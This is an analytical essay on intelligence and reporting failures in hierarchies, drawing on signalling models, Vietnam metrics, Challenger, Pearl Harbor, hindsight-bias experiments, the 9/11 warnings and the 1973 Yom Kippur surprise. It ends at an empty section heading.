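Suppose a battalion knows the enemy's strength in its sector, x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and brigade knows only that every value is equally likely. Brigade wants to send support equal to x. The battalion wants slightly more, x + b, where b is its bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the support sent and the amount it wants.

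With a bias of 0.05, exact figures cannot work. If brigade took them at face value, a battalion facing 0.40 would report 0.45. Brigade would learn to subtract 0.05, the battalion would add more to compensate, and the numbers would lose their meaning. Vague words can survive, because a battalion that wants to exaggerate has to jump to the next word up, which would bring far too much support. The model allows N distinguishable messages only if

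2N(N − 1)b < 1

When the bias b is 0.05, the left side is 0.6 with three messages and 1.2 with four. It must be below 1, so three messages is the limit. The messages might be "weak" for values below 0.13, "moderate" from there to 0.47, and "strong" above that. Brigade responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A battalion facing 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. It tells the truth because the response to "moderate", 0.30, is closer to that than the response to "strong", 0.73. With a bias of 0.25, even two messages bring the left side to exactly 1, so only one message is possible and brigade learns nothing from it.

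Even three words remove about four-fifths of brigade's initial uncertainty, measured as variance. But the words are least precise where the battalion wants to exaggerate, so brigade can hardly tell a strong enemy from an overwhelming one. If the battalion wanted instead to look successful, brigade would learn least about the sectors that reported the most success.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows the sender's bias and allows for it, so he ends up with a vague picture but is not fooled. The model therefore explains why reports lose detail, but not why a commander would believe false ones. He believes them if he underestimates the bias, perhaps because he has forgotten that the battalion also wants something. The limit on how much detail a report can convey disappears if brigade can check the claim, for example with a photograph.

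Adding an official between a decision-maker and the person with the information does not necessarily make things worse. Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* analyses a case in which a minister delegates a decision to a biased senior officer, who may delegate it again to a better-informed subordinate. The arrangement is efficient only if the senior officer's bias lies between the positions of the minister and the subordinate.

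### Structure

The sociologist Harold Wilensky, in *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), traced failures of information to features that large organisations adopt for good reasons. Hierarchy encourages subordinates to conceal and misrepresent information. Specialisation scatters knowledge among offices that compete with one another. Centralisation brings that knowledge together, but leaves it with a few overloaded people far from the events. Fixing one of these problems tends to make another worse. For example, an army that breaks up its central intelligence office to get closer to the front will scatter what the office knew.

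Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, developed the point about specialisation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term structural secrecy for the way division of labour, rules and distance keep people in an organisation from knowing what others know. In the bridge example, the patrol's report might go to the intelligence section, which files it correctly under enemy engineering work, while the operations section plans the noon crossing without seeing it. Both sections have followed procedure, and neither has hidden anything.

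The idea of structural secrecy is useful but easy to apply too broadly. Every large organisation divides its labour, so an investigator can find structural secrecy behind almost any failure afterwards. To show that it caused a particular failure, the investigator has to identify the facts that nobody put together and explain why the organisation's rules did not lead anyone to do so.

### Counting progress in Vietnam

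The American command in South Vietnam had very good communications and received an enormous number of reports. With no front line, it could not measure success by ground gained, so it counted other things. The best-known measure was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after each engagement. General William Westmoreland, who commanded US forces there from 1964 to 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so he needed the body count to judge whether his strategy was working.

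Units had reason to report high body counts because their superiors used the counts to compare them. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed army generals who had held command in Vietnam. He found that 61% thought the body count was often inflated and 26% thought it accurate within reason. They answered after American troops had left, when they risked little by disowning the statistic, but they were also criticising a system that many of them had run. Reporting a single total also left out detail, since a count of 40 dead did not show how many had been soldiers or how many bodies anyone had actually seen.

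The Hamlet Evaluation System began in 1967. American advisers in each district graded its hamlets every month on 18 indicators, half about security and half about development, and a computer in Saigon turned the grades into an overall letter from A to E. The system covered more than 12,000 hamlets, so an adviser might have to grade 50 of them, often without speaking Vietnamese. By the end of the year, it placed about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas. The reports lost some of their uncertainty at each step. A doubtful judgement about whether guerrillas visited a hamlet at night became a letter grade, then part of a national percentage that didn't show the doubt.

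Critics also thought self-interest biased the grades, because an adviser who lowered a hamlet's grade was recording a setback in his own district. A 1970 revision had advisers answer factual questions and left the scoring to a computer, which made it harder to aim for a particular grade. The data were still useful decades later, when the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used them to study where violence occurred during the war.

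The clearest evidence that a command's interests can shape what gets reported comes from a dispute over enemy numbers in Vietnam. In 1966 Sam Adams, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), found captured documents that put about 50,000 guerrillas and militia in a single province where the official count was about 4,500. He and his colleagues argued for a much higher national total, but the military command wanted to leave out the part-time militia. In August 1967 Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, warned in a cable that the higher figure would lead the press to a gloomy and mistaken conclusion when the command had been projecting an image of success. The national intelligence estimate that autumn left the militia out of its total.

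Adams called this a conspiracy to deceive the president. Others have seen a real disagreement about definitions, since a villager who sets traps at night may not belong in the same total as a regular soldier. Abrams's cable shows that the command cared how the number would look, but not that he thought the lower number was false.

Historians disagree about whether distorted reports from Vietnam misled the people at the top. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam described commanders who suppressed pessimistic reports from the field, so that Washington heard of progress that junior officers could not see. In *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts argued that presidents generally received the gloomy assessments, understood that victory was unlikely, and carried on because they thought losing would be worse. On their account, inaccurate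 body counts did not keep the White House from understanding the war. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense who had done most to promote measurement, privately doubted by 1967 that the war could be won militarily.

Gregory Daddis, in *No Sure Victory* (2011), put less weight on dishonesty. He argued that the army collected many indicators without working out which would show whether it was winning, so even accurate numbers would not have settled the question. Vietnam is therefore strong evidence that self-interest and compression corrupted the reports, but weaker evidence that they caused the war's major decisions.

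### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters, where rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap. Cold stiffens rubber, and the night before the launch had been unusually cold for Florida.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had objected that evening in a teleconference with NASA managers. They recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any previous flight. Managers from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the contract, challenged their reasoning. Thiokol's people left the line to talk privately, and one senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. When they returned,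 the company recommended launching.

Approval for a flight passed through four levels, from the contractor to Marshall, then to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally to Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. Neither Aldrich nor Moore heard about the objection. Two Marshall managers spoke to Aldrich by telephone later that evening about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings.

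The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by William Rogers, put much of the blame on self-interest. It concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of its own engineers. It also criticised Marshall's tendency to try to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. The commission thought the people at the top would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

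After years studying the records, Vaughan disagreed. She found no sign that managers had knowingly gambled with lives or broken NASA's rules. Marshall's managers treated the matter as an engineering question for their own level. The contractor had raised it and then withdrawn it, and the procedures did not require managers to send a settled question upwards. The engineers' evidence also looked weaker that night than it does now. They had seen the worst leakage past a seal on the coldest flight, but also some on a flight at 75°F. Over several years, damage to the O-rings had come to count as an acceptable risk, and that conclusion had reached the higher-level reviews in condensed form, an example of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption.

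The commission and Vaughan disagree less if we ask separately why Thiokol changed its recommendation and why Aldrich and Moore never heard of the argument. The commission's account of a company anxious to please its customer mainly concerns Thiokol's reversal. Vaughan's account is most convincing on why Aldrich and Moore weren't told, because the rules gave Marshall's managers a respectable reason not to call. But the managers were still free to tell Aldrich about the O-rings, and a manager who wants to launch is more easily persuaded by a rule that permits silence than a manager who doesn't. The records cannot show how much wanting to launch influenced them.

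The commission's claim that senior officials would have stopped the launch is also less certain than it sounds. On the morning of the flight, the company that built the orbiter told Aldrich that it could not assure him the launch was safe, because of ice on the launch pad. He considered the warning and went ahead. The warning was ambiguously worded and concerned a different danger, but it shows that an objection could reach a senior official without changing the decision.

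### When leaving things out helps

Filtering is a large part of what a hierarchy is for, though these cases can make any filtering look like a fault. If 100 patrols each write a report that takes five minutes to read, a general would need more than eight hours to read them all and would have no time to command. Nautilus Institute summarises Downs's rule that the longer the messages are, the fewer people an official can effectively receive them from. An official with two hours a day for reading can take 120 one-minute messages or 12 ten-minute messages.

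Simon (1971) made the same case about attention, which he thought scarcer than information in most organisations. He argued that a new office or computer helps only if it takes in more information than it sends out, because otherwise it gives everyone else more to read. An overseer who read everything might well understand less. The experiments with extra reports fit his argument, since players with nine reports per target decided no faster than players with one.

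Cutting levels does not avoid the problem either. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, managers who can each supervise ten people need three levels to run a workforce of a hundred, while managers who can supervise only five need four. The flatter organisation passes reports through fewer people, but its managers have less time for each subordinate and will probably hear less from them. Econlib describes a similar trade-off in government, where a larger bureaucracy gathers more information but transmits it less reliably. Nobody has a formula for finding the best size.

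The share of material that a filter removes is a poor test of its quality. A company clerk can discard 98% of the messages and serve the commander well if none of the discarded ones would have changed his decision. To choose which to discard, the clerk must know what the commander is deciding. A clerk who has not heard about the noon crossing has no reason to think that men on a bridge matter more than men in a field. Armies need to keep their plans secret, but that secrecy makes filtering worse.

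A good filter also preserves doubt. "Probably repairing the bridge, seen at 400 metres in mist" is hardly longer than "repairing the bridge", and it lets brigade see that another look might be worthwhile. A good filter distinguishes "we looked and saw nothing" from "nobody looked", whereas careless relaying turns both into "the river is quiet". It also keeps the original report available, so that someone can occasionally check the summary against it. Downs thought top officials needed redundant channels and ways to bypass the intermediate levels for this purpose, although both look inefficient.

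Biased reporting does more damage than brief reporting. A commander whose staff drops one report in three regardless of content can ask for more or wait for the next one. But if the staff drops mainly bad news, more reports filtered the same way will only make him more confident, and he can correct for the bias only if he knows about it.

The hamlet grades addressed a real problem of volume, since no one in Saigon could have read 12,000 descriptions a month. But volume does not explain why Aldrich was not told of the Challenger objection. Marshall's managers could have told him in one sentence that Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold and then changed its mind while some of its engineers still objected.

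## Signals, noise and the distortion of hindsight

A correct report can reach the right person intact and still do no good, because it arrives among hundreds of others that suggest something different. The classic study of this problem is about the Japanese attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, which killed about 2,400 Americans on 7 December 1941.

The attack on Pearl Harbor came as a surprise even though American codebreakers had been reading Japan's main diplomatic cipher for more than a year. A few senior officials in Washington saw the translations, code-named Magic. Radio operators also tracked Japanese warships by their transmissions, although they could read very little of the naval code. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked how a government that knew so much could have been so unprepared.

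### Wohlstetter's four premises

Wohlstetter called evidence of the coming attack a signal, and evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere noise. CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* quotes the main steps of her argument:

1. The signals existed. Wohlstetter wrote that the United States had never had "so complete an intelligence picture of the enemy".
2. Different offices held them. No person or agency ever had all the signals at once. The few readers of Magic saw each message briefly, and each assumed that the others would interpret it the same way.
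3. Noise surrounded them. Washington was also following the war in Europe, Japan was running a deception programme, and readers favoured signals that fitted what they already expected.
4. They became clear only after the attack. Beforehand, each one had several plausible meanings.

She concluded that governments have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work without advance knowledge. The CIA's reviewer, L. B. Kirkpatrick, admired the book but thought that postwar reforms had removed many of the weaknesses she described. He was hardly neutral, since the CIA was itself one of those reforms.

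### Three messages and their readers

On 24 September 1941, the foreign ministry in Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. An army station in Hawaii intercepted the message but could not decode it, so the staff sent it to Washington by air mail. Army translators finished it on 9 October. Colonel Rufus Bratton, who headed the Far Eastern section of army intelligence, thought it showed unusual interest in the harbour, and his navy counterpart, Alwin Kramer, marked it as interesting. Others supposed that Tokyo wanted shorter reports, or that Japanese spies were being thorough. Nobody sent it to the commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel and General Walter Short.

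On 27 November, Washington sent warnings to both men. Kimmel's was introduced as a war warning and listed the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets. Washington told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, and instructed him to take defensive measures without alarming civilians and report what he had done. Short feared sabotage by local residents of Japanese descent, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard. He replied that he had alerted his command against sabotage. Officers at the War Department read his reply and did not object. The head of war plans, Leonard Gerow, later said he had taken it for an answer to a different message. Short and the War Department misunderstood each other for ten days, even though their communications were working.

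Early on 7 December, codebreakers in Washington read an instruction telling the Japanese ambassador to deliver his government's final reply at exactly 1 p.m. Bratton saw it at about nine and tried to reach the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, who was out riding. Kramer worked out that 1 p.m. in Washington was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii, but it was also the middle of the night off Malaya, where a Japanese convoy appeared to be heading. Marshall reached his office late in the morning and wrote a warning to the Pacific commands, admitting that he did not know what the hour meant. The army's radio could not get through to Honolulu, so the signals staff used a commercial telegraph company. A messenger was still carrying the telegram when the bombs fell, and Short read it that afternoon.

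Only the third message was held up by a broken link, and even Marshall's warning did not name Hawaii as the target. The September message fits the idea of noise less well than one might expect, because two specialists picked it out. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in many other ports, which gave the message's readers an innocent explanation. Noise can therefore do harm by making a correct report look ordinary, even when it does not hide the report.

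### Whether the attack was there to be read

In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite disputed the claim that the signals existed, arguing that Washington had plenty of evidence of approaching war but none that revealed an attack on Hawaii. Magic could hardly have revealed one, because Tokyo had not told its own diplomats about the plan. The carriers kept radio silence as they crossed the Pacific. In *Pearl Harbor*, a CIA article on estimating, Northridge calls the fleet's presence "totally unsuspected".

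Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later. By then, navy codebreakers could read enough of the Japanese naval code to learn the target and approximate date of the next offensive. Kimmel's successor, Chester Nimitz, believed them and placed three carriers in ambush, and his pilots sank four Japanese carriers. Levite attributed the difference to the quality of the information, since there was plenty of noise before Midway too. But by Midway the two countries were already at war, and nobody doubted that Japan would attack somewhere. Nimitz therefore had less reason than Kimmel to doubt a warning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better information.

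After the war, navy codebreakers returned to naval messages that they had intercepted in late 1941 but could not read at the time. They found signs of a carrier force preparing for a long voyage. The Americans had held this evidence in 1941, but no commander could have understood it then, however carefully he read.

Wohlstetter had conceded much of this herself. She wrote that none of the last-minute estimates listed Pearl Harbor as a target, and that nobody knew the date or hour. Her book also shows that Japan did not make its final decision to attack until the last minute. She and Levite differ mainly over how specific evidence must be to count as a signal. Evidence of a coming war with Japan was abundant, and the leaders in Washington read it correctly. If a signal has to point to Hawaii, however, the best candidates are the September message and the carriers' disappearance from radio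 traffic, and neither would have convinced a sceptic.

That also limits how much Washington would have gained by pooling its reports. A single reader with all of them might have rated the danger to Hawaii high enough to justify more patrol flights, but he would not have found the plan. The comprehension gap at Pearl Harbor was therefore smaller than the phrase "so complete an intelligence picture" suggests. The clearest example of such a gap is Short's reply, which his superiors could have understood just by reading it next to the order it answered.

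### Whether such surprises are inevitable

In a 1978 article, the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He held that leaders cause most of the major ones, because they often dismiss correct estimates. Many other errors come from unsolvable dilemmas, and the usual reforms either demand too much of leaders' time or create new problems. Assuming the worst, for example, means acting on many warnings that come to nothing. Success is also hard to recognise, because if a government believes a warning and mobilises, the enemy may call off the attack, and the correct warning then looks false.

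Studies of surprise had mostly examined failures, which alone cannot show what separates failure from success. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl compared the two and found that governments prevented attacks when they had precise, tactical-level intelligence and leaders willing to act on it. General warnings and better imagination did much less. Nimitz had precise intelligence before Midway and was willing to act on it. In 1993 the FBI had an informant inside a group planning to bomb landmarks in New York, and it arrested the plotters while they were mixing explosives. By Dahl's account, Washington and Hawaii in 1941 had neither precise intelligence nor receptive leaders.

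Dahl's cases show that warning can be useful, which is consistent with Betts's claim that some failures will always occur. A government cannot place an informant in every group or break every code. Dahl's argument also risks being circular, because it is easy to call leaders receptive after they have acted and intelligence precise after it has proved right.

Precision alone is not enough. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research that found American intelligence had unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the 1968 Tet Offensive and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Presidents and defence officials did not widely recognise the warnings because they conflicted with the policies those leaders were pursuing. But here again, people who knew what happened next judged the warnings unambiguous, and psychologists have tested how far such judgements can be trusted.

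### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the first direct tests in 1975, in a paper that a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of four outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

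Fischhoff randomly divided the students into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened, so three of those groups received a false ending. Among English-speaking students, those who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

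Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment, and the estimate rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale, students rated the importance of the British officers' slowness to learn caution at 5.78 if they believed the British had won and 4.11 if they believed the Gurkhas had.

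These results do not yet prove a mistake, because someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about Gurkhas and may reasonably think their victory had been more likely than it looked. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which there was a right answer. In one, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the other, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for people who didn't know it. An inquiry into a disaster has much the same task, because it must judge what officials could have foreseen.

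Attempts to repeat the work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One failure, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, though pooling all its comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other, by Pinto in 2024, also looked at symptoms of depression, and its result appears in almost the same words as Seda's. The two may well report the same data, which would leave one success and one failure.

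Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide variety of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, although helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might reduce it. The bias seems fairly well established, but the ten-point effect measured in students is not a reliable correction for an inquiry's findings. The students spent half an hour on a war long past, whereas investigators may spend a year on a disaster that killed people they may have known.

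### Counting the reports that preceded nothing

When an inquiry finds a report that seems to have foretold the disaster, we can reconstruct how it looked at the time by asking how many similar reports were not followed by a disaster. If there were many, the overseer had good reason to discount this one too. A later section works through the arithmetic.

Hawaii had been put on alert three times before, in June 1940, July 1941 and October 1941, and no attack had followed. (The CIA's reviewer dates the first alert to 1941, apparently by mistake.) Intelligence officers had also lost track of the Japanese carriers before, when the ships were probably in home waters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) recounts that on the morning of the attack, the navy discovered a foreign submarine at the harbour entrance and an army radar tracked incoming aircraft. Kimmel waited for confirmation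 of the submarine because his ships had reported many that did not exist. The officer who took the radar report was expecting American bombers from California and told the operators not to worry.

The answer depends on what counts as similar. Tokyo asked its consulates about ship movements in many ports, so the September message had plenty of harmless precedents, but almost none of them asked for a harbour to be divided into numbered or lettered areas. An investigator who wants to blame someone will describe a report in enough detail to make it unique, and one who wants to excuse him will describe it vaguely. The fair level of detail is what a competent reader would have noticed at the time, and Bratton and Kramer did notice the division of the harbour.

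Disasters are also rare, so nearly every warning of one resembles earlier false alarms. A commander who has seen many of these can be excused for doubting that an attack was coming, but not for neglecting an easy precaution. Short could have sent Washington one more telegram asking whether guarding against sabotage was enough.

### The warnings of summer 2001

On 11 September 2001, members of al-Qaeda, the Islamist organisation led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, takes its title from CIA director George Tenet's remark about that summer's threat reports. According to the chapter, the president's daily intelligence briefs contained more than 40 items about bin Laden between January and 10 September. On 25 June, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism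 at the White House, told the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that six separate reports showed al-Qaeda members warning of a coming attack. Three days later, he wrote that the activity "had reached a crescendo".

Most of the specific reports suggested targets abroad, where the government responded by tightening security at embassies and moving warships out of port in Bahrain. But at home, according to *The System Was Blinking Red*, "the domestic agencies never mobilized in response to the threat", because they had neither direction nor a plan.

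The best-known document of the summer is the CIA's *Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US* (2001), the brief that President George W. Bush received on 6 August. It reported that al-Qaeda members had lived in or travelled to the United States for years and apparently had a support structure there. It also mentioned a 1998 report, which the CIA could not corroborate, that bin Laden wanted to hijack an aircraft to free prisoners. After the brief became public, the White House's *The August 6, 2001 PDB* (2004) described it as mostly background, with only two recent incidents, neither linked to the attacks. The White House was defending a president in an election year, but the brief's text supports it on this point. One of the incidents, apparent surveillance of federal buildings in New York, turned out to be tourists taking photographs.

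The brief was the 36th item about bin Laden or al-Qaeda that Bush had received that year, and no al-Qaeda attack on Americans had followed the other 35. By late July, the surge in intercepted threats had stopped. But that record is misleading, because it leaves out al-Qaeda's bombings of two American embassies in 1998 and a destroyer in 2000, as well as any plots that arrests abroad that summer may have stopped. The brief was also the year's first item devoted to an attack inside the United States, so no earlier item of that kind that year gave Bush reason to discount it. It did not identify the coming attacks, but it gave him reason to ask what the FBI was doing about al-Qaeda at home. The Commission found no sign that he and his senior advisers discussed the domestic threat again before the attacks.

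More specific facts stayed at lower levels. In July, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. No manager there saw his memo before the attacks. In August, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had hardly any flying experience but had wanted to learn to fly a large jet. Tenet heard about him on 23 August, in a CIA briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but considered it the FBI's case. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, testified that he learned of both the memo and the arrest only on 11 September.

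The senior officials therefore understood most of what reached them. The reports supported their expectation of a serious attack, probably abroad. The most useful facts were stuck lower in the hierarchy or filed with the wrong agency, like the patrol report that stays in the intelligence section while the operations section plans the crossing. It is harder to judge whether anyone should have seen their importance, because the Phoenix memo was partly a hunch and headquarters handled a great many leads.

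In its chapter on foresight and hindsight, the 9/11 Commission (2004) compared the attacks with Pearl Harbor and found, among other faults, a failure of imagination. Dahl disputes that emphasis and blames the lack of precise intelligence. The closest thing to precise intelligence was information about two men. The CIA had known since early 2000 that Nawaf al-Hazmi, whom it had connected with al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, and in late August 2001 officials realised that his associate Khalid al-Mihdhar was in the country too. A request to find Mihdhar went to the FBI's New York office marked "routine", which gave the agent 30 days. The agent was still looking for him on 11 September, when Mihdhar and Hazmi helped to hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon.

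## When a fixed belief explains correct reports away

A commander can receive a correct report, consider it carefully and change nothing because he already has an explanation for it. The brigade commander in the bridge example has already taken the engineers for a repair crew. When a second patrol sees crates on the bank, he supposes they hold tools. When a third sees wire running to a nearby house, he takes it for a new telephone line.

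Kott and colleagues blamed this habit, called belief persistence, for many of the misjudgements in DARPA's simulated battles. The commander notices each report, so none is lost in the noise, but he reads each one as something harmless. It is hard to say when the evidence should have changed his assessment, since a commander who changed his mind at every odd report would be no use either.

### How far four reports should move a belief

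Suppose an overseer puts the chance of an attack this week at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Four independent reports arrive, each three times likelier to appear if an attack is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by that ratio once for each report:

1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/99

Odds of 81 to 99 are a probability of 45%. If he instead treats each report as only 1.2 times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't, the odds rise to about 2.07 to 99, or 2%. He has taken every report into account, and each has worried him a little more, but at that rate he would need about 24 reports to reach the 45% that four should have given him.

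He could check the ratio of 1.2 against what happens in quiet weeks. If an attack would certainly produce such a report, a ratio of 3 means that the report also turns up in one quiet week out of three, while 1.2 means five out of six. All four reports would then turn up together in one quiet week out of 81 if the ratio is 3, and in almost half of quiet weeks if it is 1.2. A clerk with last year's log could probably find out in an afternoon which ratio is closer to the truth. Someone who explains the reports one at a time may never check, because each explanation sounds reasonable by itself.

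People underweight evidence even when they have no belief to defend. In experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, volunteers knew that one bag held 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew eight red chips and four blue. The probability that this was the mostly red bag is 97%, but volunteers typically put it between 70% and 80%. So some of the difference between 3 and 1.2 may be ordinary caution with numbers.

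### When a strong belief is reasonable

A final estimate of 2% does not prove that the overseer read his reports badly. If he had started at 1 in 10,000 and weighed all four reports correctly, he would have ended at 0.8%. The reports may also depend on each other. If a single military exercise would produce all four, they count as one report, and the correct estimate is 3% (odds of 3 to 99). To establish belief persistence, an investigator needs evidence of how the overseer weighed the reports as well as what he concluded.

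A strong initial belief that an event won't happen is reasonable if the event could have happened many times before and didn't, and if conditions haven't changed. If a neighbouring country has held an exercise near the border every autumn for 20 years and sent its troops home each time, another exercise is not alarming. If the country has bought bridging equipment since the last exercise, the next one is more alarming, and a commander who still relies on the old record is making a mistake.

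An overseer can also count his belief twice. Because he thinks an attack is unlikely, he decides that the enemy troops must be exercising, and then cites the exercise as further evidence of peace. One precaution is to write down beforehand what the enemy would have to do to prove the belief wrong. If the enemy then does it and the overseer finds a new explanation, he can no longer defend himself by pointing to the record.

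### October 1973

Israel had held Egypt's Sinai peninsula, up to the Suez Canal, and Syria's Golan Heights since the war of 1967. Few regular soldiers guarded either front, and the reservists who were supposed to reinforce them took a couple of days to call up, so the defence depended on early warning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. on 6 October 1973, the fast of Yom Kippur. Israel eventually pushed both armies back, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died in the war.

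The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, traced the surprise to a doctrine that Israeli officers called "the concept". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. The concept rested partly on documents from a well-placed Egyptian source, and for a time it described Egyptian thinking correctly. In late 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat stopped waiting for the aircraft and chose a limited war, in which his troops would cross the canal and stay under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles.

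Israel had already prepared once that year for an attack that did not come. In the spring, warnings pointed to an Egyptian offensive in May. Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, ordered a partial mobilisation. Published figures for its cost range from about $10 million to $35 million. The quiet that followed strengthened Zeira's reputation and made another call-up harder to justify. But the quiet was weaker evidence for the concept than it looked, because anyone who always predicted peace would also have been right in May. Historians also disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing or postponed a real attack.

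In late September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to Israel and told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an intelligence assessment of 2 October, which opens with information that a major Syrian attack to occupy the Golan Heights was expected. The analysts described the Syrian preparations in detail, then argued that Syria was far from believing it could succeed there alone, because it was too weak, especially in the air. They had used the concept to discount a report that the concept was about to fail. They had also poorly assumed that Syria would fight alone, when the Egyptian army was massing on the canal.

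The analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise like earlier ones. The Agranat Commission rejected the comparison because the size of the forces along the fronts and the way they faced were unprecedented. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Southern Command, wrote that week that the exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass his papers on. On 4 October the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria. The next day, the Intelligence Branch started to lose confidence in its assessment, but still rated the probability of war "low" or even "lower than low". Zeira changed his mind only early on Saturday. His warning came at about 4.30 a.m. and gave the hour of the attack as 6 p.m., four hours after it actually began.

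Egypt had encouraged the mistake by presenting its preparations as an exercise. In *Command Dysfunction* (1996), the US Air Force major Arden Dahl studied this campaign and two from the Second World War. He concluded that a command mostly disrupts itself, "perhaps with a little help" from the enemy.

The Agranat Commission also blamed Zeira for promising the army that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The army had built its defence plans on that promise, and the Commission found no grounds for it. Only one body in the country assessed intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defence minister and the prime minister all received the same assessment and had nothing to compare it with.

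Arieh Shalev, who ran the research department, told the Commission that he had treated the concept flexibly and re-examined it from time to time. The Commission compared his testimony with his department's documents and his remarks in meetings, and found that his assessments had never departed from the concept. This finding is much better evidence of a fixed belief than the fact that he was wrong.

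The Commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts, but it cleared the defence minister, Moshe Dayan. According to JTA, the interim report drew on 58 witnesses and 140 sessions, and many Israelis thought Elazar a scapegoat. The Commission held that he should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and extensive mobilisation by Friday, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This case against him did not depend on the concept, because he could have thought an attack unlikely and still prepared for one, given how serious the consequences of being wrong would be.

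### Whether the intelligence chief misled his superiors

Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, known as the "special means". In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph claimed that Zeira let Elazar and Dayan believe the devices were switched on and had picked up nothing, although he had refused to activate them. Zeira denied misleading anyone.

The accusation matters because silence from a working device is evidence against war. Suppose the devices would pick up preparations for war four times out of five, and stay silent in 95% of weeks without such preparations. An overseer who put the chance of war at 45% and then heard that the devices were on and silent should lower his estimate to about 15%. If they were off, he would have reasoned well from a false report, so he would have had bad information but no comprehension gap, like the gunners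 who spared Thiepval in 1916.

The Agranat Commission's findings support part of this. The commission criticised Zeira for not using "additional measures that were at his disposal", which might have revealed important information. But that criticism concerns information he failed to collect, and does not establish what he told Elazar.

The explanations by belief and by deception can both be true, because they mainly concern different people. If Zeira was sure that Egypt would not attack, he had little reason to risk exposing his best devices, so the concept could explain why he left them off. Elazar's confidence may then have come partly from what Zeira told him. But Bar-Joseph's claim cannot explain the assessment of 2 October, because the people who wrote it had the warning and explained it away.

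### The plan that Israel held before 7 October 2023

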